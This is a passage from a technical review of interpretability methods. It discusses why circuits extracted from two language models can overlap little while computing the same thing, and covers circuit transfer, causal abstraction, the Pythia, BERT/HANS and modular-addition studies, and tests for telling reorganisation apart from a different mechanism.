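Each error node belongs to a layer, so a profile can include error nodes even though a feature overlap can't. Suppose A and B both have 30% of their influence in early layers, 40% in middle layers and 30% in late layers, but half of B's middle share comes from error nodes. Leaving out the error nodes changes B's profile to 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. The total variation distance between A and B then rises from 0 to 0.15 only because B's dictionary is worse.

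Including error nodes solves only part of this problem. They have no incoming edges, so influence that would have continued back to earlier features stops at the error node. A poor fit in the middle layers can therefore make the profile look later than it is. Error nodes may also affect the overlap between layers. The prompts about paintings had the highest rate of error nodes, 17%, and Birardi and Paulo suggest this as one possible reason overlap for those prompts didn't fall steadily with depth.

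Pruning affects layers unequally. Suppose ten late features have 5% of the influence each and 100 early features have 0.5% each, so that each group has half. Keeping the most influential features until they account for 80% of the total influence retains all the late features but only 60 of the early ones, and the early share drops from 50% to 37.5%. The distribution of influence over layers doesn't need to be readable feature by feature, so it is better to calculate it before pruning.

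Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers. Assigning all of a feature's influence to the layer where it reads its input makes the influence appear in earlier layers than it would with ordinary transcoders. The profiles of A and B are therefore comparable only if both use the same type of dictionary.

Features close to the output can dominate the total influence in any model. Of the 30 top edges that Kong and colleagues list for Qwen on the name task, 21 lead straight to the logits. If A and B each had 70% of their influence in the last layer, the total variation between their distributions couldn't exceed 0.3, however much the earlier layers differed. One remedy is to leave out the last few layers and rescale the rest.

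A feature can also have high influence without determining which answer the model gives. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one US state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would switch to the second state's capital. The model switched for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs when they used their labelled groups, but for only 4.2% when they used the most influential features, chosen to have the same total influence. The comparison favours the labelled groups because the researchers could pick the best combination of groups for each pair. With one fixed combination and strength, the success rate was 31.4%, still much higher than 4.2%.

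Another way to reduce the effect of late features is to explain a target inside the model, such as a probe that detects Texas. The graph then contains no features from layers after the probe. Palit and colleagues compared graphs for probes at neighbouring layers, using one representative prompt per concept. Overlap was low in early layers but levelled off at about 0.9 by layers 8 to 12. After that, moving the target by one layer should change the graph only slightly.

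## How can the same computation yield different circuits?

Even after careful matching and comparison with a measured noise floor, overlap can be low for two reasons that don't involve a different mechanism. One network may contain several circuits that are each sufficient for a behaviour, and a search usually returns only one of them. Training may also move a step to other parts of the network, so that A and B carry out the same steps in different places.

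### Several sufficient circuits in one network

Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, and for each step the network has two parts that could carry it out alone. A search that keeps one part per step can return any of 1,024 circuits. If it picks each part at random, two searches of the same network will keep the same part for about five steps. The two circuits then share about 5 of the roughly 15 distinct parts they contain in total, so $J$ is about 0.33.

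Even a search with no random choices could return circuits for A and B that share no parts if fine-tuning made the second part of each pair slightly stronger in B. Either part could still do the job in both models.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matches the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

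The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate how different the alternatives are. Méloux and colleagues didn't require a circuit to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. They also acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks. But in their experiments, neither requiring perfect accuracy nor preferring the sparsest circuit narrowed the candidates to one.

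Language models also have parts that take over when others stop working. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who disabled important attention heads and found that other heads increased their contribution to compensate. They called this the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues (2023) observed similar backup behaviour in the circuit that picks the right name in a short narrative.

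Because of backup, the result of a step-by-step search such as ACDC depends on the order in which it tests components. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, because removing both would destroy the answer.

Attribution graphs are less sensitive to order because they record influence in a run with nothing ablated. If two features both contribute to the answer, both can appear in the graph. But a backup that becomes active only after an ablation has no influence in that run, so the graph omits it. Two models could therefore have different graphs because a component that contributes to the answer in model A is only a backup in model B.

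### Phantom specialisation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether structural differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. The researchers used a copying task and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again. The model has to predict the target.

In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands and samples words according to their frequency. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions, so there is no obvious reason for a model to need a separate mechanism for rare words.

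For each model and condition, the researchers drew three sets of prompts and used ACDC to extract a circuit for each set, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. When they removed only the circuit, accuracy fell to zero or almost zero.

The circuits appeared to be specialised by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other four models, but it was statistically reliable in all five. Circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four largest models.

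To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges found only with rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

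Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. One would expect this if several edges can do the same job, because the search would then rarely select the same one in all five conditions.

The strict core still contained most of the heads known to copy text. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with an induction head's typical attention pattern were in the strict core. The edges specific to one band came disproportionately from heads that attend mostly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

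The circuits differ in structure, but the researchers found no reliable sign that they compute different things, a mismatch the paper calls phantom specialisation. Circuits extracted from the same band showed this mismatch too. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions, yet a circuit extracted from one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band as on the original set.

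The result doesn't seem to depend on ACDC. EAP-IG selected quite different edges, whose overlap with ACDC's was 0.28 to 0.60. Its circuits performed at most 4.6 points better on their own band than on others. However, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach even half of the models' accuracy.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly between bands than the added edges did. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the two bands of more common words, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. The paper attributes this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits for common words.

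### Swapping activations between rare and common words

The researchers also compared the bands without using the extracted circuits. They ran one prompt with rare words and another with common words, then copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other. They checked whether the model then predicted the target of the prompt they had copied from. At the best layer in each of the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The average success rate differed by at most 0.4 points from the rate for two prompts from the same band.

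These swaps show that the models represent the answer in much the same form for rare and common words. They are weaker evidence that the models compute the answer in the same way. The best layer for the swap was late in every model, and it was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. A vector copied that late may already contain the answer, whichever steps produced it.

One real difference between the bands was that the final answer emerged later for rare words. When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, the answer emerged 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The circuits reproduced this delay, but the researchers couldn't explain it.

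### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Finding no functional difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one, so the researchers built a task with two routes to an answer and trained ten small transformers on it. A cue at the start of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under the first, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a given word in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give the given word's partner from a memorised table.

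Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. These six therefore used separate routes for the two rules, and the researchers extracted their circuits in the same way as before. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule, 0.21 between circuits for different rules and 0.14 between random circuits of the same sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

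The tests can therefore detect two routes when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two fine-tuned versions of a model may differ much less than that.

The transfer test could have missed small differences, because its chance of detecting an own-band advantage fell below 80% when the advantage was smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The added edges had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, which was statistically significant in all five models.

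The paper suggests that this advantage is a side effect of the ablation method, which replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers set them to zero instead, the advantage disappeared. But in the three largest models, zeroing reduced accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage in these three models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation is therefore still possible.

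The study also can't detect specialisation below the level of whole components. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together and treated each head or MLP block as a unit. Two bands could use different features inside the same MLP block without affecting the circuits. The paper leaves open whether circuits made of features show the same pattern, so its results may not apply to attribution graphs.

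A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement. After a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The main comparison covered three frequency bands with matched word lengths. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band. Band-specific edges produced 94% to 99% as much gain on other bands as on their own. Circuits were at most 1.9 points more accurate on their own band than on the others, and this advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M.

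In the subject–verb agreement task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the uneven transfer between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the uneven transfer in the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the activation swaps for subject–verb agreement.

### From one model to two

These comparisons all vary the inputs to a single model with fixed weights, so it was reasonable to expect a shared mechanism from the start. A and B have different weights, and fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism. The comparisons still show that a search can return circuits from one unchanged network that have an overlap below 0.4 and work about equally well. The same effect could explain a low overlap between A and B, but this is an inference that needs to be tested by checking whether each model's circuit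 works in the other.

The paper also separates three reasons why circuits can vary: the search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent ways of computing the answer. The results directly support the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to disable several circuits in a targeted way and see whether the others still work. Only the third would describe models A and B themselves rather than how researchers extract circuits from them.

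Within each Pythia model, overlap was almost uncorrelated with how well circuits transferred. Hanna and colleagues had found a strong correlation, but they compared circuits for different tasks. Overlap may be a useful guide to transfer when mechanisms differ greatly, but not when the differences are small. Pooling models of different sizes can also create a correlation. For 47 of 80 pairings of a structural measure with a functional one, a correlation across all five models disappeared or reversed within individual models.

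Circuit variation isn't always harmless, even within one model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked every edge by its importance, then compared the rankings. The combinations formed about five groups when the criterion was a rank correlation of at least 0.6. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number.

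Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20%, though a model with one general method of addition should do equally well whichever number comes first. This correlation doesn't show that the different circuits caused the errors. In the copying task, by contrast, the four larger Pythia models were at least 93% accurate in every band. If A and B fail on different kinds of prompts, phantom specialisation becomes a less convincing explanation for their low overlap.

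### When training moves a step to other parts

Training can also change which parts of a model carry out a step. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and of ten copies of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer, singular "cabinet".

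At each checkpoint, they measured a head's importance in two ways. To test whether the head was sufficient, they replaced its output with its output for "The key to the cabinet" and measured how far the model's preference moved from "are" to "is". To test whether it was necessary, they replaced its output with its average over many prompts and measured how much of the preference disappeared.

Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training. It got 99.0% of prompt pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, after 143,000 steps. Early on, heads 7 and 2 of layer 15 carried almost all of the information about number to the verb. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so until the end, with head 2 of layer 15 as a weaker second route. The leading pairs at the start and end contain three distinct heads and share one, so their overlap is 1/3.

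The neurons' connections changed as different heads became important. Early in training, the most important neurons mainly sent information to head 7 of layer 15 or read from it. As head 7 of layer 13 became more important, neurons in earlier layers began sending information to both heads. By the end, most of the important neurons were connected to the layer 13 head.

Many of the neurons stayed the same. At step 8,000, the researchers needed 42 neurons at the subject's position to account for half of the effect. At step 18,000, they needed only 21, all among the earlier 42, so the overlap is 0.5. Of these 21, 18 were still in the set at the end of training.

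Pythia-410M also reorganised. Its ten copies had a median accuracy of 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training, but none had the same three leading heads at both points.

For the final version of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons at the subject's position detect and strengthen the plural, head 7 of layer 13 carries this information forward, and eight neurons at the last position promote or suppress the correct verb form. Replacing the whole circuit's activations moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The circuit worked about as well on sentences with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia.

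The neurons persist, which suggests that the early model took the same steps through a different head. This would be reorganisation. However, the researchers built and tested this full circuit only for the final model. They also compare the change to grokking, in which a network first memorises answers and later replaces this solution with a more general one, which would be a different mechanism. Testing the early circuit on other kinds of sentences would help to distinguish reorganisation from grokking.

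Yao and colleagues also describe a broader study by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who traced circuits for four tasks, including subject–verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. The algorithm stayed stable while individual heads and circuit size changed. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study covered models with up to 2.8 billion parameters but compared circuits at the level of whole heads and didn't test whether the changes in components affected what the circuits do.

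Both studies concern pretraining, which usually involves far more text than fine-tuning. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so Pythia-1B trained on roughly 34 billion tokens between steps 2,000 and 18,000. A short fine-tuning run may not move a step of the computation to a new head. It could more easily change the balance between existing routes, such as the two that Pythia-1B still had at the end of training.

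### At what level are two computations the same?

Whether A and B take the same steps depends on how finely we describe the steps. All models that answer correctly do the same thing if the description is only "names the capital of the state that contains the city", but no two fine-tuned versions do if it includes every weight. The claim that two models perform the same computation with different parts can therefore seem arbitrary, because a researcher could make any two models agree or differ by changing the description.

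*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that even a single head could keep its general role in picking a name while carrying different internal signals for different prompt templates.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. To apply it, the researcher first states an algorithm with named variables, such as City, State and Capital. A mapping $\tau$ then specifies which activations represent each variable and which value they stand for. Méloux and colleagues call a mapping consistent if translating into the algorithm before a step gives the same result as translating afterwards. For the step from State to Capital, this means

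$$\tau_{\text{Capital}}(f(h)) = g(\tau_{\text{State}}(h)).$$

Here $h$ is the set of activations that represent the state, $f$ is what the network computes from them, and $g$ is the algorithm's rule for finding a state's capital. If $h$ represents Texas, the activations $f(h)$ must represent Austin.

The algorithm also has to predict the effects of interventions. If the researcher changes State from Texas to California, the algorithm's answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Patching the corresponding activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt should change the network's answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

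With this definition, A and B perform the same computation, relative to a stated algorithm, if each has a mapping that passes the test. The mappings can refer to different features in different layers, so both models can pass even if their features are organised differently. The researcher still chooses the level of description, but the claim can now be wrong. For example, if nothing in B represents the state, B doesn't implement the three-variable algorithm. Both models could still implement a coarser algorithm that goes from City to Capital, so they can be the same at one level and different at another.

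More than one algorithm can pass the interchange test on the same network. For example, we can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These formulas use different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a small XOR network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

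A similar ambiguity could arise in a language model, as in the Dallas example. Copying an activation that already represents "Sacramento" changes the answer just as copying one that represents California does, so a researcher who uses only this question could mistake a representation of the capital for one of the state. Asking for the state's largest city would help distinguish them, because an activation for California should then lead to "Los Angeles".

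Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange accuracy captures only part of causal abstraction. The full theory also requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, and a causal justification for omitting any component. An algorithm that goes only from City through State to Capital would not meet this standard for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it omits the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

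## When do matching outputs come from different computations?

Circuits that do the same job often share few parts, but low overlap is not always harmless. Two fine-tuned models can use different methods and still match on a test because it contains few inputs on which those methods give different answers.

### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT, an early transformer from Google, 100 times on MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two versions gave the same label to 93.1%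 of the examples on average.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That assumption fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, where the subject and object swap places, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

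But the versions' scores were fairly consistent in five of HANS's six main categories. For example, all 100 versions scored only 1% to 14% when the second sentence was a continuous part of the first but didn't follow from it. A different set of new inputs could therefore have made the versions look much more alike.

These scores don't show whether the versions use distinct strategies or one strategy to different degrees. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this by mixing the weights of two versions in varying proportions:

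$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

Mixing two of the five versions that did best on the word-overlap examples, or two of the five that did worst, generally kept the MNLI error low as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. Mixing one version from each group raised the error at intermediate values of $\alpha$.

Grouping the models by these barriers gave two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences roughly as unordered collections of words. Those in the larger cluster used grammatical structure but tended to rely on a different shortcut, predicting that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. The researchers also found clusters among models trained to recognise paraphrased questions. As training continued, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it, so longer training would probably not have merged the two clusters.

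Models near the border between clusters behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed in their MNLI scores, so the ordinary test contained some sign of the difference. The two studies show that fine-tuned versions of one model can match on a test and generalise differently. Neither extracted circuits, so they don't show that low feature overlap would have revealed the difference in generalisation.

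*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides some evidence on overlap within single models. For the seven pairs of task variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant, overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant's data. A functional difference may therefore lower overlap only moderately, leaving it far above chance.

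### Do newer models split in the same way?

Some more recent experiments found even clearer splits. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained from scratch to turn statements into yes/no questions. For "The bird that can sing has flown", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb and gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can", and gives an ungrammatical question. Both rules give the same question when a sentence has only one auxiliary.

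The researchers trained 80 copies with different random seeds and tested them on sentences that separate the rules. With several mixtures of training data, the copies scored close to either 0% or 100%, but this split depended on model size. When 90% of the training data favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%.

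*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports the same split among 79 models that all had perfect accuracy on familiar inputs. These models match on the original task more closely than the BERT versions do, which makes them a stronger example of models that score equally but follow different rules. But their training data was deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning produces such a split.

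Other results are more stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models trained with three seeds preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the scale compresses scores below chance, so going from 0% to 50% accuracy raises the score by only about 0.07. The same scale would hide much of the variation among the BERT versions, most of which scored below 50% on the difficult examples. Three seeds are also much less likely than 100 to include an unusual model.

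Evidence on large fine-tuned models is limited. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Models fine-tuned on the same data also may not match on ordinary tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy varied considerably across five seeds on some standard language tasks.

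In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six models scored at least 98%. In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads appeared to produce the signal for "yes" or "no". In the Llama and Gemma models, the signal was already present before the layer with the most influential head, and no small group of heads stood out. The researchers conclude that similar performance doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

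Their results are also compatible with reorganisation. Changing the activations at the numbers' first digits affected the answer in all six models, so the models may compare digits in a similar way but use different parts to do it. The researchers looked for the signal only in the two directions along which activations varied most, so they could have missed a weaker signal earlier in the Qwen models.

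### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks trained on modular addition seem to reach the same answers by different steps. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the first used an algorithm they call Clock and the second used one they call Pizza.

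Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour covers 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, in this case (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3, so it has to use the formulas

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y.$$

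These give (0.87, 0.5), the coordinates of 1. The calculation multiplies values from one number by values from the other, which ordinary attention makes possible.

Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values. In a simplified version that Zhong and colleagues give, a midpoint $(u, v)$ becomes

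$$\left(|u| - |v|,\; \frac{|u+v| - |u-v|}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For 10 and 3, this is about (0.18, 0.09), at an angle of 27°. The nearest hour is 1, at 30°.

The midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 6 and 7, so Pizza gives a weaker score to the correct answer for 10 + 3. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself and the method can't find the answer. The trained network reduces this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. On one circle, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

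$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing between consecutive numbers.

Zhong and colleagues used these formulas to tell the networks apart. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also measured, from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's logit was of the distance between the two numbers. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A small change to either number's embedding had nearly the same effect on the fixed-attention network's output, as Pizza predicts, but the effects differed in the ordinary network.

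Removing circles also revealed a difference between the two networks, which give the same answers when intact. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain distances between the numbers. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With three circles left, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary one 100%.

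### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both networks use the same algorithm. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons associated with one circle in the original trained networks. In both networks, these inputs arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as expected if the network averages two points, whereas Clock should have produced a circle. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks statistically, found only a small difference between the two designs, and concluded that Clock doesn't arise naturally.

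In both networks, the neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle. It isn't obvious how this fits with the earlier finding that distance had much less effect on the ordinary network's correct logits. The two measurements concern different stages of the computation, so the first-layer evidence alone doesn't show whether the networks work the same way through to the output.

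*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clock and Pizza as two implementations of a more general algorithm. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several circles identifies the correct one. At this level the networks do the same thing, even if they combine the two numbers differently within each circle.

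Some networks learn modular addition without a circular arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust finding across studies of the task, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for one. All of these networks learned from scratch, and the main comparison was between attention designs, so these results don't show how often two fine-tuned versions of one model end up with different algorithms.

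### What each hypothesis predicts

Once the steps are specified, reorganisation and a different mechanism make different predictions. If A and B both go from city to state to capital, they should agree on new cities whose states and capitals they know. They should also respond in the same way when a researcher changes the state in both models:

$$\text{answer}_A(x;\ \text{State} = s) = \text{answer}_B(x;\ \text{State} = s)$$

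for every prompt $x$ that the description covers and every state $s$.

If two models produce matching outputs through different mechanisms, at least one input or intervention should make their outputs differ. For example, this should happen if model B links Dallas directly to Austin and the other model does not.

| Test | A | B, if reorganised | B, if it uses a direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about Dallas | Austin | Austin | Austin |
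| Ask about Lubbock | Austin | Austin | Austin only if B has learned another link |
| Ask about Dallas, but change Texas to California internally | Sacramento | Sacramento | Austin |

A clear disagreement between A and B is evidence against reorganisation, while agreement only makes reorganisation more plausible. But a disagreement can have simpler explanations, which the researcher has to rule out. B might use the same steps as A and fail on Lubbock because it hasn't learned that Lubbock is in Texas. Asking B which state Lubbock is in would test this. If B correctly names the state and, when asked separately, the state's capital, but still can't name the capital of the state containing Lubbock, a direct link from Dallas to Austin becomes more likely.

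Matching answers can also be misleading, because B may have memorised direct links for Lubbock and hundreds of other cities. Only an obscure town or an intervention would then reveal the difference. If B still uses the two-step route but relies more on the shortcut, changing Texas to California might weaken "Austin" without making "Sacramento" the top answer. The researcher should therefore compare the models' scores for each answer as well as their final answers.

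A hypothesis about the mechanism can help researchers find inputs on which the models behave differently. Sun points out that a model with a separate algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is finite. HANS is similar in that its designers started from likely shortcuts and wrote sentences for which those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Does a difference matter if no input reveals it?

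Someone choosing between A and B might reasonably ignore an internal difference that never affects an answer. This objection is strong for modular addition, because anyone can check all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59, and a user who only needs the sums has no reason to prefer Clock or Pizza.

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Developers have to test a small sample, and they don't know in advance what users will ask. Two models can differ even on short, ordinary prompts like the sentence about the doctor and the lawyer. Versions with 0% and 66% accuracy on such sentences would have looked interchangeable from their MNLI scores alone.

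Internal differences can also matter when developers change a model after testing it. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, correcting A's link from Texas to Austin could update its answers for every city in the state. If B had memorised each city's answer separately, developers would have to correct each one, even if A and B had given the same answer to every prompt before the move.

Any two models might behave differently on future inputs, whatever their feature overlap, so this possibility doesn't make low overlap evidence of a different mechanism. Low overlap is more useful as a reason to look for a prompt on which the models behave differently, especially when the unshared features suggest where to look. If B's graph for Dallas contains no Texas feature, for example, the researcher can start with prompts about small Texan towns whose answers B is unlikely to have memorised.

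## Which tests separate reorganisation from a different mechanism?

When overlap is low, researchers can look for inputs on which A and B disagree, but finding none doesn't show whether the models take the same steps. To find out, researchers also have to intervene inside the models. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because they may show that there is no difference left to explain.

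### New inputs and baselines

The first test checks whether the behavioural match holds on new prompts, such as questions about small towns that appear in neither model's fine-tuning data. If A and B agree on all 300 prompts, their disagreement rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 1%, since the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

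If the models make mistakes, the researcher should also check whether they fail on the same prompts. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of prompts (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% agreement is no evidence that they work the same way. Agreement of 95% means that they mostly fail on the same prompts. This would be expected if they take the same steps, but some prompts may be hard for any method.

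The second test compares the overlap between A and B with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated extractions from one model. If A and B overlap about as much as two extractions from A do, variation between extractions is enough to explain the low overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting each circuit at least three times and keeping the parts that most extractions select. In its Pythia models, this raised circuit accuracy by about 5 percentage points and hardly changed how well the circuits transferred.

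### Does A's circuit work in B?

Circuit transfer is the third test. The researcher selects a circuit in A and measures its faithfulness in B. In symbols, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ means that no part keeps its clean value. Only the list of parts comes from A. All the weights and activations are B's.

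The score for A's circuit in B needs to be compared with the scores for B's own circuit and a random circuit of the same size. If A's circuit scores 0.75 in B, B's own circuit scores 0.875 and the random circuit scores 0, then A's circuit works almost as well in B as B's own.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* ran this test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions about quantities after reading a sentence with an irrelevant low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. The measure was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the irrelevant number. Each circuit contained the top 5% of connections.

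| Model tested | Irrelevant number | Its own circuit | The other version's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | 0.917 | 0.291 |
| Qwen instruct | Low | 0.890 | 1.863 |
| Llama base | Low | 0.678 | 0.405 |
| Llama instruct | Low | 0.408 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base | High | 0.998 | 1.103 |
| Qwen instruct | High | 1.066 | 0.875 |
| Llama base | High | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| Llama instruct | High | 0.864 | 0.571 |

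Random circuits scored within 0.01 of zero, so the two versions share something in every row. Their Jaccard overlap was always 0.47 to 0.49, while transfer ranged from 0.166 to 1.863, so overlap was almost useless for predicting transfer. A transfer score above 1 means the circuit overshoots the full model, perhaps because it leaves out parts that work against the answer, and shouldn't count as better than a score of 1.

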